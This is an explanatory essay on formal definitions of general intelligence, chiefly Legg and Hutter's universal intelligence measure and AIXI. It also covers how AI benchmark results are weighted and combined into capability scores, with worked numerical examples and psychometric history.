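# Formal definitions of general intelligence and the aggregation of AI benchmarks into capability scores

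## The parts of a capability score

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task. Researchers who measure it in AI systems usually want a single number per system, called a capability score, and they get one in two ways. Some start from a mathematical definition. The best known, from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), adds up the reward a system can expect in every environment a computer could simulate. Others combine the results of existing tests into an index, as the research institute Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis do.

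Such numbers can disagree. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it at 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1 from the rival laboratory Anthropic. On Epoch's index the order flips: Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable. Neither organisation need have made a mistake. They chose different tasks and combined the results differently. In its simplest form a capability score is

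$$S(m)=\sum_{t\in T} w(t)\,s(m,t)$$

where m is the model, T is the set of tasks, s(m,t) is the model's score on task t, and w(t) is the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. Somebody has to choose the tasks, the way of scoring each one, the weights, and the rule for combining them, which here is a plain sum. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the same expression for AI tests in general and sets two other rules beside it: take the system's worst result, or take its best.

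An invented example shows how much hangs on this. Two models take three tests:

| | Coding | Law | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 65 |

With equal weights, A leads 70 to 68.3. If customer support counts for half the total, B leads 67.5 to 60. If customer support is left out, A leads by 20 points. If only the worst result counts, B leads by 35.

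Real task sets involve the same kind of judgement. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) aim to measure general ability at multi-step work that a model does by itself. They test eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and law. They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from elsewhere. That is a reasonable choice for an investor, but a civil servant might want a different list.

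A model's score on a single task depends on the setup. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, the foundation got a score of 62.7% with its standard software around the model and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's models. Answer keys can also be wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions at rates from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another, GSM8K. The chart behind those figures plots precision among 50 flagged items, so the rate for GSM8K as a whole is probably lower.

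No choice of weights is neutral. If every conceivable problem counted equally, no method could beat any other on average, because each problem a method does well on would have a mirror image it does badly on. Mathematicians have proved versions of this, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Hernández-Orallo objects that the real world does not meet the theorems' conditions, since a problem and its mirror image are rarely equally likely. But this objection relies on a view about which problems turn up more often, and a set of weights expresses such a view.

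The plain sum also requires scores in comparable units. If one task is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second dominates the total. Some methods don't use a sum. Epoch AI, for example, fits a statistical model that jointly estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each AI model is.

### Agents, environments and benchmarks

The formal definitions use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. The system being tested, called the agent, sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent and the coin-tossing apparatus is the environment. The guess is an action, the fallen coins are the observation, and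 the dollar is the reward.

With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses "one" can expect $50 over 100 rounds, and an agent that always guesses "two" can expect $25. This expected total is the agent's value in that environment. Guessing "two" becomes the best strategy once each coin lands heads more than two times in three. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, "two" wins 81 rounds in 100 on average and "one" wins 18. An agent that counts heads and adjusts its guesses will do well with either pair of coins, while the agent that always guesses "one" does well only with the fair pair.

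A language model repairing a program fits the same description. The agent is the model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies tools, prompts and memory. The environment is a folder of faulty code, and the reward is 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, contains questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and the score is the share answered correctly. Several benchmarks used together form a suite. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine that make up the Intelligence Index, including one on customer support in banking and one on scientific programming.

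A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, a spread narrow enough to be noise. A saturated benchmark adds nearly the same amount to every leading model's total, whatever the benchmark's official weight. Stanford HAI found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

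*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of separation between top models with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the models become indistinguishable. The standard error is calculated from the square root of the number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. A test of 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had only 100. If the best model scores 92% on that test and the fifth 90%, the standard error is about 4 points, R is about 0.5, and the index is 0.78, which the paper classes as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions counted, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the index almost zero.

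By their method, 29 of 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions. When they used the full number instead, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed, so it is more robust than the classes.

### What psychologists did with the same problem

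Psychologists had to make these choices a century earlier, as Legg and Hutter recount. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet published a test of 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits. He compared each child's raw score with the scores of children of the same age. Lewis Terman had to revise the test for the United States because the French age norms did not fit American children. Binet's tasks relied on language, which disadvantaged deaf people and anyone tested in a second language, so David Wechsler later added non-verbal problems. Wechsler also wanted results reported by area alongside the total.

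The profile of scores by domain is still useful. Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index, but Lee gives it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable scores 167. Someone choosing a model to write software would do better to compare the software engineering scores than the overall ranking.

Psychologists found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the scores correlate positively. Charles Spearman named the common element in these scores the g factor, for general intelligence. Where correlations are strong, the choice of tasks and weights matters less, since any broad selection will put people in roughly the same order. Psychologists still dispute what g is. Louis Thurstone preferred seven primary abilities and Howard Gardner several separate intelligences, while a popular compromise puts g at the top of a hierarchy with specialised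 abilities below it. These correlations come from human test-takers, so showing that AI models have the same pattern, and for the same reason, requires separate evidence.

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is hard to apply to machines. It began as the ratio of mental age to actual age, multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. A modern IQ is a position within a population, on a scale where the average is 100 and, in the United States, one standard deviation is 15 points. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right when the average model gets 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Its IQ among models is 115. If the average rises to 70 a year later and the standard deviation stays the same, those 60 right answers give the model an IQ of 85. The reference population changes every few months for machines, much faster than for people, and *Analysis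 of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) observes that it is not even clear which machines belong in the average.

Legg and Hutter conclude that machines need an absolute measure. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test but sets the scale by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a stronger new model does not automatically lower the scores of older ones. Scores can still change as Epoch adds data and refits the scale. Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to 166 by the time Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported on it in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

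Giving machines human intelligence tests and scoring them against the human population does not solve the problem either. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that, as Hernández-Orallo recounts, averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human mean. It had a separate routine for each familiar type of question and could do nothing else, and Sanghi and Dowe said outright that it was not intelligent. The test designers had assumed, safely enough for humans, that anyone who can continue a number series can do other things too. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, identify this as the assumption that fails for computers. Current language models have also been trained on data that include many similar tests, which is why *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) denies that human intelligence tests have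 any validity for machines.

### Three readings of one number

A score of 80 on an index could mean that a model is good at the tasks in the index. It could also mean that the model has breadth and would do about as well on other tasks. The most ambitious reading is that the model would work out how to reach a goal in an unfamiliar setting.

The claim that a model is skilled at the listed tasks needs the least evidence, but even that claim can be wrong. According to Stanford HAI, critics accused Meta in 2025 of entering specially tuned variants of its Llama 4 model on a leaderboard and perhaps training on test questions. Meta disputed the accusations.

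To infer breadth from a score, one has to assume that the listed tasks represent the rest. A pollster can generalise from 1,000 randomly chosen voters to a country, but nobody picks benchmarks at random from all possible tasks. Designers favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers can train models on the same kinds of task, so the list probably makes models look more broadly capable than they are. Some direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the results useful,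 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), while scores on checkable tasks kept rising.

The ambitious reading is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They compare Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers modified it. A program with a thousand specialised routines and a switch to select among them would be broad, but it would still fail at any task the routines didn't cover. Hernández-Orallo argues that detecting the difference requires testing general systems on problems that neither they nor their designers have prepared for.

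### Who relies on the number

Buyers use these scores to choose a model, but models with the same score can differ on the benchmarks that matter to a particular buyer. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both score 61 on the Intelligence Index, and Astra costs 75% more per task at its highest effort setting, so a buyer who compared only the scores and prices would keep Sol. Artificial Analysis found that Astra's hallucination rate on the factual knowledge benchmark had dropped from 92% to 51%, which a firm doing legal research might pay more for. A call centre that upgraded would pay more for a model that did slightly worse on customer support.

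Laboratories use overall capability in their safety cases. Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5, the danger of the model acting against its developers' intentions, as very low, partly because the model is "not more capable overall" than one already on general release. Anthropic also checked separately for covert capabilities. This check was necessary because a model that is less capable overall can still be better at the particular skill that creates the risk.

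Akhtar and colleagues warn that saturated benchmarks can mislead policymakers about real differences between models. National comparisons carry a similar risk. In March 2026, Stanford HAI put the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one at 2.7%, based on ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The percentage means little because ratings of this kind have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to both would reduce the lead to 1.6%. By the standard formula for chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This is a modest lead in voter preference, and officials can't infer from it that the models are nearly equal in other abilities, such as cyber-attack.

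Forecasters extrapolate capability scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment in which METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). The evidence included progress on Epoch's index, and Mowshowitz says the assessment led many people to expect transformative AI sooner. Such forecasts can err in either direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who relied on METR's time horizon found by February that predictions made in January were too conservative. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on both METR's measure and Epoch's index had roughly doubled in speed, but allows that models could saturate the underlying benchmarks without being artificial general intelligence.

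## Universal intelligence: expected reward over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would work for any machine, so they could not start from a list of human skills. They looked instead for features shared by psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Practically all the definitions describe an individual interacting with something outside itself. Many tie intelligence to success, which implies a goal, and many stress learning or adapting, which implies that the individual does not know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter therefore defined intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition does not mention memory, reasoning or language. They treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they allow that a machine might succeed through capacities humans lack.

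To turn this phrase into a number, they had to decide how to measure success in one environment, which environments to include, and how much each should count.

### Success in one environment

The agent and the environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Formally, the agent is a rule that takes the history of everything sent so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. In the Two Coins Game, for example, the agent that always guesses "one" gives that guess probability 1 whatever the history. The formal description is the same whether a program or a person pressing buttons produces the guesses.

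The agent also learns its goal from the reward, much as a dog learns from treats what its trainer wants. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude agents that don't understand language.

Total reward, the obvious measure of success, depends on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads 936 to 900.

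Researchers in reinforcement learning usually deal with this by discounting, which shrinks rewards more the further off they are. At a discount rate of 0.95 per round, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and 0.004 if it is a hundred away. An agent judged this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The measure of intelligence would also depend on which discount rate somebody chose.

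They drop the discount rate and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of an agent π in an environment μ is then its expected total reward:

$$V_\mu^\pi=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+r_2+r_3+\cdots\,]\le 1$$

Here r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on.

The Two Coins Game described earlier does not qualify, because it goes on for ever and its total reward has no upper limit. A version that gives a reward of 1/1,000 for each correct guess and stops after 1,000 rounds would qualify. With fair coins, always guessing "one" has a value of 0.5 in this version. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that counts heads loses little, because it needs only a few rounds to notice the bias. Another version that qualifies gives a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Half of the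 possible reward depends on the first toss, so an agent that learns from experience learns too late to get much reward.

The preference between early and late reward is now part of each environment, and the final score combines environments that favor early reward with ones that give more weight to late reward. Nobody has to pick a discount rate, but the weights on the environments indirectly determine the overall preference.

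One might object that the framework limits an agent's total reward to 1, while the universe sets no such limit. Legg and Hutter (2006) reply in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the universe does not give out rewards. A reward is an interpretation of what has happened, as pain is for a person who touches something hot. Strictly, a separate goal system should monitor the environment and issue the rewards, and the limit would apply to that system. Legg and Hutter include it in the environment for convenience. They keep it out of the agent because an agent that controlled its own rewards could simply give itself the maximum.

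### Which environments to include

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range" as every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. They require computability because most conceivable environments follow probability rules with no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them, and most would contain no pattern for an agent to learn.

The restriction to computable environments still allows chance, because the definition requires only that the probabilities be computable. No program can print a typical infinite sequence of random coin tosses, but a very short one can specify that heads and tails are equally likely. Known physics, including quantum theory, is also computable in this sense. Some philosophers think that the universe as a whole is not computable, often because they want to leave room for free will. Legg and Hutter answer that computable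 approximations have been extremely accurate so far, so an agent that could handle computable environments would most likely cope with the real world too.

A plain average over all computable environments is impossible because there are infinitely many of them. If each had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, and if each had zero weight, they would add up to zero. Some environments therefore have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter use this point to answer critics who cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that all problems count equally.

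### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but gives 58 next. 58 counts as wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same problem, since many rules fit what it has seen so far. If simple environments count for more, agents that assume simple rules will do better on average.

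More intelligent agents will not do better every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player will be saying yes every time by the 13th note, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure that gives credit for the sensible choice, so they judge agents by their average over many environments.

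The definition of universal intelligence measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion digits with no pattern have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can print them. Most strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that simulates it.

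Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 5 more bits to describe than another counts 1/32 as much, and one that takes 20 more bits counts about a millionth as much. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum of the agent's values:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of admitted environments and K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ. The formula has the same parts as the general capability score in the previous section: a set of tasks, a score on each, a weight for each and a sum. Unlike that score, it doesn't require anyone to pick the tasks or weights one by one, but the choice of reference machine can still change which of two agents scores higher.

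An invented example with three environments shows how steep the weights are:

| Complexity | Weight | Agent A's value | Agent B's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

B is perfect in two of the three environments, while A is poor in one of those two and useless in the other. A still scores higher overall, 0.0189 to 0.0166, because it has a small lead in the simplest environment, which has the most weight. With equal weights, B would average 0.83 and A 0.27.

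The definition keeps the total weight finite by requiring that no program be the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 satisfy this, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Without the requirement, there could be 2ⁿ programs of each length n, each with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so every length would add 1 and the total would be infinite. The requirement keeps the total at or below 1, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

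A finite total also means that a finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats this as a bias in the measure. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. The exact cut-off depends on the reference machine, but one always exists. A hundred bits is about the information in a dozen typed characters, and any realistic simulation of legal work or software engineering would take far more.

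The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they point out that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature. For example, elementary particles make up galaxies, and organic molecules make up mammals. They accept that simplicity can be a sensible criterion for choosing between algorithms. But a learning program may do well to prefer simple hypotheses even if the world is not simple.

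This objection is hard to answer. Mathematically, the weights do have to shrink somewhere along an infinite list, but they could shrink in many other ways. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theorists agree on little beyond discarding an option when another is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Whatever the weights, this rule would rank an agent above another that never beats it and sometimes does worse. It would not determine whether A or B in the table is more intelligent.

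### Complexity is not difficulty

The measure gives complex environments little weight, which may seem odd because many psychologists link intelligence to handling complexity. Legg and Hutter reply that a complex environment need not be difficult. They imagine one with intricate relations between actions and observations that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Describing it takes a long program, but an agent that does nothing succeeds perfectly. On their account, a problem is difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex.

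Universal intelligence weights environments by their complexity. Weighting them by difficulty is also possible, but it would not give agents credit for applying Occam's razor correctly. The razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works. An agent trying to identify its environment has to compare descriptions of environments, and the length of a good strategy does not show which description is more likely.

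The environment that always gives a reward adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it does not affect the ranking, much like a saturated benchmark in an index.

### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check whether their formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. The first agent acts at random. It collects some reward, since some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it never takes advantage of a pattern. Its score is low but not the lowest possible. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because reversing the rewards turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. To score near the bottom, an agent has to understand its environments well enough to avoid reward consistently.

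Deep Blue, the chess computer, also scores very low. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment, so it has a tiny weight. Suppose the shortest program for chess took 500 bits (an invented figure). Perfect play would then add 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to the score, a decimal with 150 zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit. Raising an agent's value by just 0.01 in a 10-bit environment would add about 0.00001, which is far more. Deep Blue gets little reward in such simple environments because it can only play chess. By the same arithmetic, an AI model that went from hopeless to flawless at tax law, but improved at nothing else, would hardly raise its score.

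A basic learner scores higher than Deep Blue on universal intelligence. It keeps a table of the reward that has followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it can learn simple regularities in many environments.

It also misses some very simple ones. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can go up or down, and it earns a reward only when its action differs from the one before. The perfect strategy is to alternate, but the table doesn't record previous actions. An agent that keeps statistics on its last two actions, observations and rewards will find the pattern.

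That agent is still short-sighted. In another environment, a playground slide, resting at the bottom in round k gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴. Climbing in round k gives no reward, but sliding down in the next round gives 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Resting forever yields 1/16 in total, while alternately climbing and sliding yields 1/3. An agent that maximises only its next reward will usually rest. Legg and Hutter's two-step planner climbs because it maximises the sum of the next two rewards.

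This ordering is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it only informally. They say that the table-keeper beats the random agent in almost all environments. It probably loses in the alternating game, since it tends to repeat whichever action was last rewarded, while the random agent switches half the time. To score higher overall, it must make up for such losses in other environments. Legg and Hutter admit that more complex agents are usually hard to rank, and they don't know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing human senses, so they suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

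*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) argues that definitions based on success across environments are too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and extreme pressure, and some viruses infect several species, yet few people would call them intelligent. This is a fair criticism of the informal definition, but it largely doesn't apply to the formula. To score well, a tardigrade would have to learn thousands of simple games like the slide, and tolerating cold would not help. Chen also says that such definitions undervalue planning for the future. The slide game is a counterexample, since the agent that plans earns more than five times as much.

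AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised before the measure existed, has by definition the highest universal intelligence possible on a given reference machine. Legg and Hutter show that an agent's score equals its value in a single combined environment. This is like drawing an environment at random, with its weight as the probability, and placing the agent in it without telling it which one was drawn. No agent has a higher expected reward in this setting than AIXI.

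AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones higher initial probabilities, and updates the probabilities after each observation. It then evaluates every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces these ingredients to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence; Occam, who favoured the simple ones; Bayes, who supplied the rule for updating; and the mathematician Richard Bellman, who supplied the method of planning.

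The Two Coins Game illustrates this updating. Suppose there are only two hypotheses: either the coins are fair, or each lands heads nine times in ten. Describing the biased coins takes 5 more bits, so AIXI starts with odds of 32 to 1 in favour of fair coins and guesses "one". The probability of two heads is 0.81 if the coins are biased and 0.25 if they are fair, so each double head multiplies the odds of bias by 3.24. Three double heads in a row multiply them by 34, which slightly outweighs the initial 32 to 1, and AIXI switches to "two". Each extra bit of complexity doubles the evidence a hypothesis needs.

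AIXI performs best on average, but not in every environment. In the $10 notes example, it would accept the 13th note and be shot. A program written for one particular environment can beat AIXI there, but AIXI makes up the difference in others.

### Computing cost

The framework measures time in rounds and ignores how much computing time, memory or energy an agent uses in each one. Suppose an environment shows the agent the product of two large prime numbers and gives a reward of 1 for the correct factors. A program that spends a billion years trying every possible divisor has the same value in this environment as one that answers in a second.

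Several other definitions include such limits. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen reports a 2018 survey of experts in which Wang's definition was the most popular of nine, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing with it.

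Legg and Hutter call such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing power is unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to it and the definition need not mention it. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they used so much computation. Nor would we call a rat that learned and solved problems as well as a human more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter do think efficiency matters, but they treat it as a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computation.

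The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would be highly intelligent if it did well across all environments, because they judge an agent only by how well it performs.

The example of the rat shows that a small brain adds nothing to intelligence, but not that a score without a time limit is useful for comparing real systems, where an answer that takes a billion years is as useless as no answer. The formula partly accounts for how quickly an agent learns from experience, since rewards missed while learning lower the agent's score. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and makes efficient learning the core of a rival definition.

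### Why nobody can calculate the score

No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Running all programs from the shortest upwards until one produces the object doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them in advance. A short program that is still running after a year might be about to print the object, or it might never stop.

Anyone who finds a program that computes an environment knows that the environment's complexity is no greater than the program's length. A longer search can find a shorter program, which lowers this bound and raises the environment's estimated weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states formally that complexity can be approximated from above, and the weights therefore from below. But in general the searcher never learns how close the estimate is. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the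 Universal Intelligence Measure*, describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and concludes that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Practical versions test an agent on a sample of environments and use a computable measure of complexity.

Legg and Hutter do not think this disqualifies the definition, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter prefer to define the ideal first and then look for better tests of it. Anyone who defines general intelligence as a high score on a fixed set of benchmarks faces the same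 risk, because developers can build a system specifically for those benchmarks.

The comparison has a limit. Statistical tests can show conclusively that an infinite sequence with an obvious pattern is not random, but a poor result on a sample of environments is weak evidence of low universal intelligence unless the sample covers most of the weight. Nobody can calculate exactly how much it covers.

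### The score as a continuum

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. It uses "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as a median human and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. In the report's example, an ASI would have to reliably beat tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

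They place these stages on a continuum of universal intelligence, which they call the Legg-Hutter score, with AIXI at the far end. Because the score comes in degrees, they see no need to define exactly where AGI or ASI begins. They say their use of the score "is not literal", and they do not calculate it for any system.

The formula supports part of this picture, since it puts all agents on a single scale with an upper limit. But it does not establish where humans fall on that scale, which Legg and Hutter had left open in 2007, or how large the gap is between humans and AIXI. The report's thresholds come from comparisons with people, which the original definition was meant to avoid. Genewein and colleagues also warn that the smooth scale may hide uneven performance, where a system far exceeds humans at some tasks and falls short at others.

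Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI should not be compared with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, so at first it would not know English and would fail a law exam that any current model passes. The fair comparison is with a model's architecture and training algorithm together, scored on average reward over a whole lifetime of learning. Another option is to give AIXI the model's training data first. Even then, a more specialised system such as a large language model might do better on a particular set of benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set of tasks grows broader. Existing benchmarks are far from that limit, so we can infer little from AIXI's optimality about which real system will lead on them.

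They respond to the complaint that "all computable tasks" is too broad by suggesting that the set could be limited to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would give every other task zero weight and invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A softer version would make tasks of human interest more probable without excluding the rest. Either way, somebody would have to decide what interests humans now and in the future, which would bring back the human judgement that the 2007 formula was designed to remove. But the score would better reflect performance on the tasks that people want AI to do.

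Genewein and colleagues also see a possible link between the theory and current practice. Training a large model to predict text amounts to training it to compress text, and the ideal way to compress data is to find the shortest program that produces it. Training on enough varied data might therefore approximate the predictive half of AIXI, with planning added on top. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they note that modern AI has mostly not developed from this theory. They also list as unsolved how to measure general intelligence beyond the human level with a finite set of practical tests.

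## How the choice of reference machine changes who counts as intelligent

Universal intelligence weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the computer that runs the program. A rule that takes 3 bits to write on one machine might take 8 on another, much as a task that needs one line in one programming language can need a page in another. Legg and Hutter require only that the reference machine be universal, meaning it can imitate any other computer given a suitable interpreter. Infinitely many machines meet this condition, and they can give the environments very different weights.

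### Why prediction survives a change of machine

Legg and Hutter rely on a standard result called the invariance theorem. Suppose the shortest program for some object x on machine U is 500 bits long. To produce x on machine V, one can give V an interpreter for U, followed by those 500 bits. If the interpreter takes c bits, then

$$K_V(x)\le K_U(x)+c$$

The constant c is the same for every object. If c is 1,000 bits, it hardly matters for an object whose shortest program is a billion bits long. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in this field therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

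In prediction, evidence can correct for a poor choice of reference machine. In the Two Coins Game, AIXI began with odds of 32 to 1 in favour of fair coins. On another machine, the fair coins might take 5 more bits to describe than the biased ones, and the odds would be 32 to 1 in favour of bias. If the coins were fair, three rounds in a row without a double head would overturn those odds, after AIXI had made a few bad guesses. Jan Leike and Hutter state the general rule in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the upper limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

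Even for prediction, the guarantee covers only the long run. Two machines can lead to different predictions from the same short record. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) says many people see the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory.

A ranking of agents has no such safeguard, because the formula multiplies each value by its weight and no later evidence corrects the weights. Agents also get less evidence than predictors do. In the coin game, everyone sees the coins, whatever they guessed. But an agent that wrongly believes a door leads to disaster never opens it, so it never discovers the mistake.

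### A ranking that reverses

In an invented example, two agents are tested on a maze and a card game. On machine U, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 8, so the maze has a weight of 1/8 and the card game 1/256. On machine V, the lengths are swapped.

| | Value in the maze | Value in the card game | Score on U | Score on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.113 | 0.029 |
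| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.041 | 0.101 |

A scores almost three times as high as B on U but less than a third as high as B on V, even though the agents are the same and each game's complexity differs by only 5 bits between the two machines.

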